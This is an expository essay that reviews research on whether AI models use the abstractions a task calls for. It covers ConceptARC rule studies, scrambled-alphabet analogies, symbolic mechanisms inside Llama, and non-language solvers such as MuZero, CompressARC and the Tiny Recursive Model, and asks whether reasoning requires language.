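Mathematics lacks some of the controls that ARC-AGI has. The models learned from a vast amount of mathematical writing, in words as well as notation, so their success is little evidence of what they could do without it. In April, the Foundation argued that language models can automate work in a field only if they know enough about it and can have their answers checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, since computers can check proofs, so the results are weaker evidence of how well models would do in fields such as history or management, where no such check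 exists.

According to Faisal, the organizers of ARC Prize think the recent proofs draw on the same abilities as their games, such as planning, memory and exploration. GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest the overlap is partial. By July it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Poor memory in the official test explains some of the low score. But even with its reasoning preserved, it scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average person who walked into the testing center.

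## Do models use the abstractions a task calls for?

ARC-AGI scores count correct answers, whatever rule produced them. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles in the same style, the solver has to output the middle color in a row of cells. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that received the colors as numbers, used another rule: find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but it ignores the cells' positions. In a row of three different colors in random order, the second-smallest number is in the middle only a third of the time.

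Researchers can look for such rules by asking the model what rule it used, testing the same rule many times, changing a problem's surface while keeping its structure, or tracing the computation inside the model.

### Asking for the rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models all 480 ConceptARC tasks and asked for a rule along with each answer. The tasks cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and their designers meant them to be easy for people. The models saw the tasks as either numbers or images, and could run code. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit them at all. They compared the models' answers and rules with those from an earlier study in which people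 saw the tasks as images.

| | Correct answers | Intended rule, among correct answers | Intended rule, among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23.5% |
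| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | at least 54.0% |

When the puzzles were presented as numbers, o3 solved slightly more of them than people did, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for more than a quarter of its correct answers. The figure for people was 9%, counting only the rules that the researchers could classify. Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 did, although its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower, so accuracy did not reliably show which model had identified the concept.

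The gap between people and models is less certain than these figures suggest. Nearly a fifth of the human rules for correct answers were missing or unclear, and the earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers. People also saw colors while the models received numbers, and someone given a table of numbers might sort them too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that other researchers had taken high scores on this same numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

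A stated rule may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the answer followed from the stated rule, but this doesn't show that the model used the rule. Across three runs of 48 tasks, a model's stated rule stayed in the same class in only about 55% of cases.

When the tasks were presented as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of tasks but solved only 29%, and Gemini solved about a quarter as many tasks as it stated the intended rule for. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could state the intended rule and still produce the wrong answer.

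In a smaller experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC-AGI puzzles with marks such as "?" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that training on such puzzles had adapted the model to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process, for example if its software joins neighboring marks into one token.

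### Ten tests of the same rule

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. They made 100 tasks per concept and gave each task ten test grids, because a rule that works by accident will probably fail on at least one of them.

The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right on average. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If a model had either a rule that always worked or nothing useful for each task, the two figures would be about equal. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 63.5% accuracy would get all ten grids right on about 1% of tasks. The actual result is in between. Models may often have had a rule that worked for only some grids, or they may have had the right rule and made mistakes writing out the answer. The scores don't show which explanation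 is correct. The study also didn't test the leading closed models.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states for different tasks. The tasks grouped mainly by what the solver does to the objects, such as recoloring, removing or moving them, rather than by the 16 concepts. Moving is an abstraction too, since it covers many shapes and scenes. The grouping therefore suggests that the models had formed abstractions, but not that they organized tasks as the designers did. It also doesn't show that they lacked concepts such as "inside", because a model could use that concept to choose which objects to move, and its hidden states would still be most similar to those for other tasks about moving.

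### Scrambled alphabets

If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people say that *i j k l* becomes *i j k m*. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on most problems of this type. But the alphabet appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, so the model might have been continuing familiar strings without any general concept of the next item in a sequence.

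A counterfactual test replaces the familiar material in a problem while keeping the relation. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) gave people and GPT-3 a made-up alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t*, along with problems in which letters move two places instead of one. GPT-3 did worse on these than on ordinary problems.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and GPT models on alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place and on alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet and averaged 75%. The models did worse as the alphabets became less familiar, with GPT-3 averaging 49% and GPT-4 45%. The models could usually name the next letter in the new alphabets, so misunderstanding the alphabets wasn't the cause. On the hardest problems, both people and models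 did badly with every alphabet, so we can learn little from those problems about the effect of familiarity.

Lewis and Mitchell also used number puzzles in which the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three table. When the gap was in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 solved 81% of the puzzles and people solved 72%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people got 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed either score. GPT-4's method therefore depended on the familiar layout but not on the digits.

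Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that GPT-4's trouble with scrambled alphabets came from counting rather than analogy. In one of their problems, *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*, and the solver has to change *k w b f* in the same way. In the made-up alphabet, *m* comes two places after *v*, as *t* does after *f*, so the answer is *k w b t*. A solver who loses track of positions will get this wrong even if they understand the analogy. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it what to use the code for, it used the code to look up the positions of letters and then did about as well as people.

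Many of GPT-4's remaining errors followed a different valid rule. For example, you can turn *x k l y w* into *x y l k w* by sorting the letters into the order of the made-up alphabet or by swapping the second and fourth letters. Applied to *h r q a j*, sorting gives the expected answer, *j r q a h*, while swapping gives *h a q r j*. Answers that followed another valid rule made up 46% of GPT-4's errors and 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. So following an unintended rule can lower a score as well as raise it.

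The reply by Webb and colleagues has two weaknesses. They told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could also write out its reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from the written steps. Trouble with counting also doesn't explain GPT-4's errors on the number puzzles, because it correctly located the gap in all nine positions Lewis and Mitchell checked.

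In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) repeated the scrambled-alphabet test with newer models, giving each model 1,200 problems.

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
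| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people averaged on the two-place problems in Webb and colleagues' work. GPT-5.4's scores show that a language model can do these analogies almost perfectly, but they don't settle what GPT-3 and GPT-4 were doing. Some models may have been trained on these problems, since the benchmark has been public since 2024 and Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet.

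The weaker models' scores may be too low because Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each problem. The models had the most trouble repairing sequences that contained a wrong letter, and Qwen solved only 3% of the two-place problems of this kind. In Webb and colleagues' study, all ten of GPT-4's errors on the same kind of problem followed a valid alternative rule.

### Questions that are easy for people

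A model can beat people at scrambled alphabets and still fail at simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures with 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three variations that require the same skill. The researchers kept an original only if at least three out of four people solved it, and they chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

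The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right on one try. Nobody tested people on the variations or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

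Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the models nearly always get at least one of the 16 tries right. A model can meet this very low bar by solving one of the four questions once. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on one try and only 97.9% when one success in four tries was enough, so most of its few failures were on questions it got wrong every time.

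Even so, the failures don't seem to come from missing abstractions. A model that lacked the idea behind a group of questions should tend to fail all four. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variation but almost always solved the other three, so something about that question must have caused the failures.

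Models often answer wrongly because they misread the picture. One AI judge attributed 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and a second attributed 72%. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped little on visual tasks. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses in models.

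Most of the remaining errors on this exam therefore come from misreading images, partly because of what the exam contains. Images accompany 58% of the questions, and only four of the 136 groups ask the solver to work out a rule from examples. The researchers also wrote questions about analogies, but none passed their checks for quality and difficulty. The exam is therefore only weak evidence about how well leading models form abstractions, though it is good evidence that they misread pictures.

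Seeing and abstraction are also hard to separate completely. To count keys bunched on a ring, a viewer has to treat each partly hidden shape as one key. Beger and colleagues found that models' rules for ConceptARC puzzles mentioned objects and shapes less often than people's rules did, and cells, rows and values more often. A model that is poor at judging what counts as an object would make mistakes that look like errors in perception.

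In about 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved a more familiar problem than the one it was given. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed a condition to make that answer wrong. In these cases the model could read the question but applied an abstraction that didn't fit, much as GPT-5.5 did when it mistook an ARC-AGI-3 game for Breakout.

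### Variables inside a language model

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so some researchers look at the computation directly. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the model patterns such as "tree lamp tree, fish road fish, moon glass", where the next word should be "moon". In "tree lamp lamp, fish road road, moon glass", the next word should be "glass". The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on associations between them. Psychologists have used patterns like these to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. The model got 95% right after two examples.

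Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Yang and colleagues found that three kinds of head, at different depths, handle the "moon" example in turn:

1. **Turning words into variables.** In the early layers, when the model reaches the second "tree", some heads look back to the matching word and record that it came first in its group. The result mostly drops the word "tree" and keeps its role, which we can call A. The same happens at the second "fish".
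2. **Applying the rule.** In the middle layers, other heads look back from the end of the text to the last place in each complete group. They find A both times and predict that A comes next.
3. **Turning the variable back into a word.** In later layers, a third set of heads finds the word that plays role A in the unfinished group, which is "moon".

To test whether these heads cause the answer, the researchers copied their activity from a second prompt into the original one. The second prompt might be "lamp tree tree, road fish fish, glass moon". The third word of each complete group is the same as before, but it now repeats the second word instead of the first, so its role is B and the correct answer is still "moon". Copying the activity should change nothing if the heads carry only words, but if they carry roles, it should shift the model toward the word in role B of the original prompt,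 which is "glass". The model's preference shifted toward "glass", even though that is the wrong answer to both prompts. The copied activity must therefore have carried something about the role, and not just a word or a finished answer.

Switching off the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero. Switching off less important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were off. Llama therefore needs these heads for this task.

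Yang and colleagues see their results as support for the old claim that abstract reasoning requires some form of symbol processing, but not for the claim that symbol processing has to be built in. The variables behave somewhat like Newell and Simon's symbols, because the model can attach them to any word and use them to find that word again. But the heads also kept some information about the particular words, so the variables were not fully abstract. The experiments tested one model on rules that depend only on whether two words are the same, so they don't show that the model solves harder problems this way, or that every reasoning system must.

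The follow-up *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examined when such variables develop. Li and Webb trained small networks, most with about 90 million weights, on similar patterns of arbitrary tokens. They then replaced a network's internal pattern for role A with its pattern for role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. When the vocabulary had only 50 tokens, the answer never switched in networks that had just learned the task, but with 500 or more tokens it nearly always did. Networks with small vocabularies developed the variables only after much longer training.

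In another experiment, each token always played the same role during training, so the networks could learn which tokens went with which role instead of learning the rule. They answered nearly all the ordinary test questions correctly, but swapping the internal patterns had almost no effect. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed. Those networks had reached the right answers without the intended abstraction, which could not be seen from their scores on the ordinary questions.

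Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama, and they applied the rule differently. Attention heads weren't essential either, since a simpler kind of network without them passed the same swapping test. None of these networks was trained on natural language, though their input already consisted of discrete tokens.

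## Can AI become general without learning from language?

Li and Webb's small networks learned an abstract rule without any natural language, but they could complete only one kind of pattern. To refute the claim that a learner needs language to become general, someone would have to build a general machine that has never trained on text or on data made from text, and nobody has. The systems that come closest learned from games, video or colored grids, and some handle many more kinds of problem than others.

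### What researchers expect

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence starts with the ability to model a changing world and choose actions in it. Mice can do this with brains about a thousandth the size of ours, without language or huge amounts of training data. Tenenbaum thinks AI developers should start with this ability and add language later, as happens in children, instead of hoping that the ability will emerge from predicting text.

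His main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. The model reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from a picture, then simulates the next few moments with approximate physics. It needs no training on falling towers, and it can answer new questions, such as whether bumping the table will knock off more red blocks or yellow ones. In a later version, a language model turned a written description of the blocks into a simulation program, and the program's predictions matched people's judgments almost as well.

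These programs show that some reasoning about unfamiliar situations can take place outside a language model, but scientists wrote much of the physics themselves, so the programs don't show that a machine can learn what it needs without language. Tenenbaum acknowledges this problem. To solve it, his group proposes a system that writes a small program to model each new situation, for example to judge how strong a canoe racer is, given that she raced with a stomach virus. The prototype uses a language model to retrieve what might matter and to write the program, so it depends on training with text.

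Tenenbaum also points to the uneven abilities of language models. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult high-school mathematics contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. This argument is weaker now that the best models answer nearly all the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that machines should learn how the world works mainly from video. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, which is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The estimate assumes that the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second.

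The comparison doesn't show that the two kinds of data are equally useful. Rothschild's example of the stolen bicycle suggests that most of a video is irrelevant to any given conclusion. LeCun's answer is that a model should predict an abstract representation instead of every pixel, leaving out unpredictable details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. If this works, the model itself does the selecting that Rothschild credits to a speaker.

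Lupyan and colleagues predict instead that such systems will struggle with analogies, other people's minds, and skills unrelated to survival.

### Learning from games

In 2019, DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned chess, Go, the Japanese game shogi and 57 Atari games without any text. It uses three learned functions. The first turns the current position into a hidden state. The second uses a hidden state and a possible move to predict the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to end.

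To choose a move, MuZero simulates many continuations by applying these functions repeatedly, about 800 times per move in board games. It doesn't need to be given the rules to do this. Its hidden states are trained only to predict moves, rewards and outcomes, so they can leave out whatever doesn't affect play and don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

In all three board games, MuZero matched or beat AlphaZero, an earlier program that had been given the rules. This is good evidence that a machine can learn to plan with abstractions that are not words. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays Go can't play chess. Each copy is what Chollet calls a skill program, though the method used to train it is general.

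MuZero also needed 20 billion frames of practice on each game in its main Atari experiment, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. This counts heavily against it under Chollet's definition of intelligence. Its success in board games is weak evidence that it could understand other minds, because both players can see the whole board and neither can have a false belief about where the pieces are.

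### Learning from video

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, follows LeCun's proposal. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict them. Instead of predicting pixels, the model predicted the lists of numbers that another copy of the network computed for the hidden parts.

The developers then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a robot arm's movements would change these representations. A person gives the system a picture of the desired result. The system predicts the effects of many possible sequences of movements, picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the picture, carries out the first movement, and plans again. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up objects and put them elsewhere in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts.

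V-JEPA 2 is more general than MuZero in one respect, since a single model works with new objects in new rooms. However, the tasks took a few seconds each, and for longer ones people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. By choosing these subgoals, people did part of the abstraction. To have V-JEPA 2 answer questions about videos, Meta connected it to a language model.

Video generators have attempted a wider range of problems. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, then checked whether the resulting video showed a solution. For a maze, the instruction might be to move a red square along the path to a green one. Nobody had trained Veo 3 specifically for these tasks. Given ten tries, it solved 78% of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, the previous version.

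In analogy tasks, Veo 3 saw an object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. It often succeeded when the change was in color or size, but did worse than chance when it was a reflection or a rotation. Lupyan and colleagues would expect a model without language to have trouble in roughly these cases, but Google trained Veo 3 on videos with written captions. Users also give it instructions in words, which a language model may rewrite before the video model receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model given the images alone could not reliably solve several of the tasks, so the video model probably contributed to the solutions. Their study still can't show what a video generator would learn without captions.

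### Compressing a single puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents *CompressARC*, a program that, unlike a model trained on a million hours of video, is not trained on anything before it sees the puzzle it has to solve. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, it starts a new network with random weights and searches for a short description of that puzzle's grids.

Imagine sending a puzzle to someone who has the same network. The network turns a block of numbers, z, into a probability for every color in every cell, so the sender only has to transmit z and correct the network's mistakes. The program looks for a z and a set of weights that keep this message short:

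1. It draws z at random. For each number in z, it keeps an average and a spread, which start close to those of pure noise.
2. The network uses z to fill in all the grids, including the missing answer.
3. The program adds up the cost in bits. Cells whose color the network thought unlikely cost more, and so do numbers in z that differ from pure noise. The missing answer costs nothing, since nobody has told the program what it should be.
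4. It adjusts the weights, averages and spreads slightly to reduce the cost.

After 2,000 rounds, which take about 20 minutes, the network's version of the missing grid is the program's answer. In symbols, the cost is

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(N(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big) - \log_2 P_\theta(\text{known grids} \mid z)$$

μ and Σ are the averages and spreads of the numbers in z, and θ stands for the network's weights. The first term is the number of bits needed to specify z, and the second is the number needed to correct the grids. A number that remains pure noise adds nothing to the first term, while one whose average has moved from 0 to 1 adds about 0.7 bits. The method relies on the idea that a rule shared by all the grids is cheaper than a separate description of each, and that the shared rule will also fill in the missing grid correctly.

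In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes. The solver must color the top box red, the bottom blue, the left yellow, the right green and the middle magenta, and leave the corners black. After 50 rounds, CompressARC had copied the lines into its answer. By round 200, it was drawing blobs of color that stopped at the lines, and by round 350, it had matched each color to the correct direction.

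Liao and Gu then looked at what z contained. Of its 18 parts, 14 had become pure noise, and the other four held the positions of the lines and a table pairing each color with a direction. The program had separated the rule from the layout of each grid, which is a clear case of abstraction without words. In some repeated runs, though, one of the four useful parts also turned into noise, and the program then typically failed to find the answer.

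CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved three of them (0.75%). The comparison shows that CompressARC's design matters, but not which part of it, because the two systems differed in both their networks and their training goals.

Liao and Gu designed the network by hand for these puzzles. By default, it treats a puzzle the same way after a rotation or a color swap. It also has a ready-made place to store facts that link colors with directions, though it has to work out those facts. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has almost no experience but a good deal of built-in knowledge. A search program with hand-written rules had already solved 40% of a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without learning anything.

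The result is also less direct evidence for compression than it may seem, because the formula doesn't count the network's 76,000 weights. Even at one bit each, the weights would take up more space than an uncompressed puzzle of eight full-size grids, which needs about 24,000 bits. The program therefore minimizes only the part of the message that the receiver still needs after getting the trained network.

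### Revising an answer

Another group of small solvers learns from many puzzles but still uses no text. In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and credited the model's brain-inspired design, which has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found instead that HRM's performance depended much more on the loop around its two modules than on the modules themselves. HRM's score of 32% on hidden puzzles is still impressive for its size. But when the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary network of the same size, the score on public puzzles fell by only about five percentage points. The loop feeds HRM's answer back into the model for revision. Allowing a single revision raised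 the score by 13 points, and with eight passes the score was twice as high as with one.

Most of this benefit seems to come during training. A model trained to revise its answer over up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

ARC Prize also found that training on other puzzles helped HRM little. When the researchers trained it only on the worked examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%. HRM's training includes the examples for every puzzle on the test, but never the missing answers. During the test, HRM receives a grid and a code identifying its puzzle, but not the examples. It can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't trained on, so unlike a person, it needs more training before it can start a new one.

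Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with two layers and about seven million weights. It works with the puzzle's input x, a current answer y, and a hidden state z:

1. The network updates z six times, each time using x, y and the latest z.
2. It updates y once, using y and z.
3. It repeats these two steps until it has done them three times, which completes one round of improvement.
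4. It starts another round from the y and z it has reached, for up to 16 rounds.

The network therefore runs 21 times in each round and 336 times in all. During training, the program compares y with the correct answer after every round and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it starts from. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares z to a chain of thought because it records how the model arrived at its current answer. Unlike a written chain of thought, z consists only of numbers, and the network that produces it was not trained on text.

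TRM seems to benefit from keeping its answer and its working separate. It solved 87.4% of difficult Sudoku puzzles, compared with 71.9% when it stored both in one hidden state. A network with four layers solved only 79.5%, probably because it memorized more of the 1,000 training puzzles.

TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than the 37.0% and 4.9% that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger language model, scored at the time. But TRM needs a code for each puzzle, and training it takes about three days on four powerful processors. To produce an answer, it solves up to 1,000 rotated, shifted and recolored versions of the puzzle and picks the most common result. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) found that this voting contributes to its score.

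### Small solvers in late 2026

These methods improved during 2026, but much more slowly than language models did. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) used only one hidden state by letting some of its numbers change quickly and others slowly, and reading the answer only from the slow ones. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev et al., 2026) limited how much the hidden state could change at each step. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) matched TRM with a small network that trained in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

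*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system that uses no neural networks. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns. It takes about 30 seconds per puzzle on ordinary hardware, and people can read the programs it finds.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
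|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 20% | about 4% |
| HRM (2025) | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM (2025) | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| Glass and colleagues (2026) | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues (2026) | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| AlexNot (2026) | not reported | 13.3% |

The differences on ARC-AGI-2 are small. The test has 120 puzzles, so AlexNot solved about 16 and Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model about 14. Scores for the same system can also vary between studies. Glass and colleagues cite 16.0% for the Universal Reasoning Model, a related system, but Shakhvalieva and colleagues got 7.5% when they retrained it.

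A stronger entry without a large language model, the network with 76 million weights, scored 35.69% in the 2026 competition after training from scratch. Frieder's system, which is built on a language model, scored 87.22% on the same track. Language may not explain the whole gap, because Frieder's model is over 2,000 times larger and developers may have trained such models on many similar grids.

None of the solvers in the table is close to being general. Each was built for puzzles that turn one grid into another. They can't choose actions, so they couldn't play the ARC-AGI-3 games without a redesign. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model solved 98% of difficult Sudokus and 85% of large mazes after training on each type. Qwen3.6-27B, a language model without such training, solved no Sudokus or mazes from these sets, but it solved 36% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and can also write programs and answer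 questions. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that language models could use small solvers as tools for narrow problems.

Even within one kind of puzzle, a small solver may not learn the general rule. In another of Shakhvalieva and colleagues' tests, the model was given a list of numbers and a target, and had to work out which operations (adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing) would produce the target. The targets in training were all between 0 and 101. One version of the model got 99.6% right in this range but only 17.9% for targets from 102 to 201. For a second version, the training procedure corrected the same number of steps in the model's working, but different ones. This version scored lower on the familiar targets but got 71.2% of the larger ones right, so it had learned more of the general rule.

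### What a fair comparison would hold equal

These systems differ from language models in size, computing power and amount of training, as well as in whether they learned from text. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to train networks of the same design and size, with the same amount of computing power, on material about the same events. For example, they could train two networks on the same videos, giving one transcripts of the speech and the other an equally long stream of meaningless symbols, so that both had the same amount to process.

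The network with transcripts might do better only because the speakers mentioned facts that the pictures didn't show. To test this, researchers could give a third network those facts as tables of who did what and when. If it did as well as the network with transcripts, sentences would not be essential, though tables that could express everything the speakers said would be close to a language.

The tests would have to be wordless and equally unfamiliar to all the networks. They should also cover the areas where Lupyan and colleagues expect trouble. A reasonable start would be versions of the cookie test for false beliefs, the relation-matching tasks that researchers give crows, and new games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

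None of the systems above comes from such an experiment. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Acuaviva and colleagues, made a partial comparison by giving a language model and a video generator similar extra training on visual puzzles. The video generator generally needed fewer examples to learn them, which suggests that video can be better preparation for visual puzzles than text. But the two models had learned from very different data beforehand, and the video generator's training had included written descriptions.

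No machine has become general without learning from language, but this is also only weak evidence that language is necessary. Companies have spent many billions of dollars on language models, and Tenenbaum says large experiments with his approach would need only a tiny fraction of that. Until someone tries the alternatives on a comparable scale, their narrowness could be due to a lack of language or investment.

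## Do language models need words to reason?

The most general AI systems so far learned from human language, but they might not need words each time they solve a problem. Researchers have tested this by training language models to carry out intermediate steps in hidden states or in made-up symbols instead of writing them in words. Both methods can work, but reasoning in hidden states has done much worse than written reasoning on long, hard problems.

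### Does brain research show that language models can't think?

In November 2025, Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, argued in an essay for The Verge that language models can't think. He wrote that "human thinking is largely independent of human language", as quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, relying on Fedorenko and colleagues' account of the brain evidence. Since language models are models of language, he argued, they imitate how people communicate and not how people think. If he is right, it would be bad news for companies that hope to reach general intelligence with such models, according to Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*.

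There is good evidence that adults can do many kinds of reasoning without language, but this doesn't show that neural networks can't learn to reason from text. Similarly, people can learn to cook from cookbooks even though others learn without them.

Riley's argument also assumes that a system trained on language must work in language, but language models compute with hidden states. Rothschild cites a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board. The network's hidden states came to encode the positions of the pieces, and changing those states changed the moves it predicted.

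In *The Larger Language Mistake*, the blogger rollofthedice2 argues that if language reflects the sophistication of human thought, as Fedorenko and colleagues say, it must share some structure with that thought. Proofs, plans and explanations are products of reasoning, even if the brain does the reasoning and the writing in different places, so a model that predicts them well may have to learn some of the reasoning behind them. This shows only that a language model could learn to reason, not that it does.

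Riley has a stronger argument about knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. rollofthedice2 replies that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding involves. That may be true, but the reader probably still couldn't ride. Text is a poor source for some skills, which limits what a model can learn from text alone but doesn't prevent it from reasoning about what it has learned.

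Riley also predicted that language models would only remix existing knowledge. The open mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026 are strong evidence against this. In a follow-up, he claimed that more text won't be enough to produce all-knowing robots. That could well be right, but it is much weaker than the claim that language models can't think.

Riley also argues that people who lose language can still think, but a language model without language is left with "literally nothing at all". The claim about models is true of training, but experiments can test whether models also need to write words while they reason.

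### One concept in three languages

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku found the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Many of the same features, including those for smallness and opposites, were active in all three languages, while others determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

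The shared features suggest that the model represents smallness in a form that is not specific to English, French or Chinese. But these features had stronger direct connections to English words, and answers in other languages depended more on additional features.

Wendler and colleagues had found a similar bias in 2024 in Meta's Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text. As the model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, they converted the hidden states of its middle layers into words, as if each were the last layer. The English word "flower" appeared before the Chinese one. The model may translate through English, or its concept of a flower may lie closer to the English word than to the others. Wendler and colleagues preferred the second explanation. Their method can only return words or parts of words, so it would produce the nearest one even if the hidden state represented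 something more abstract.

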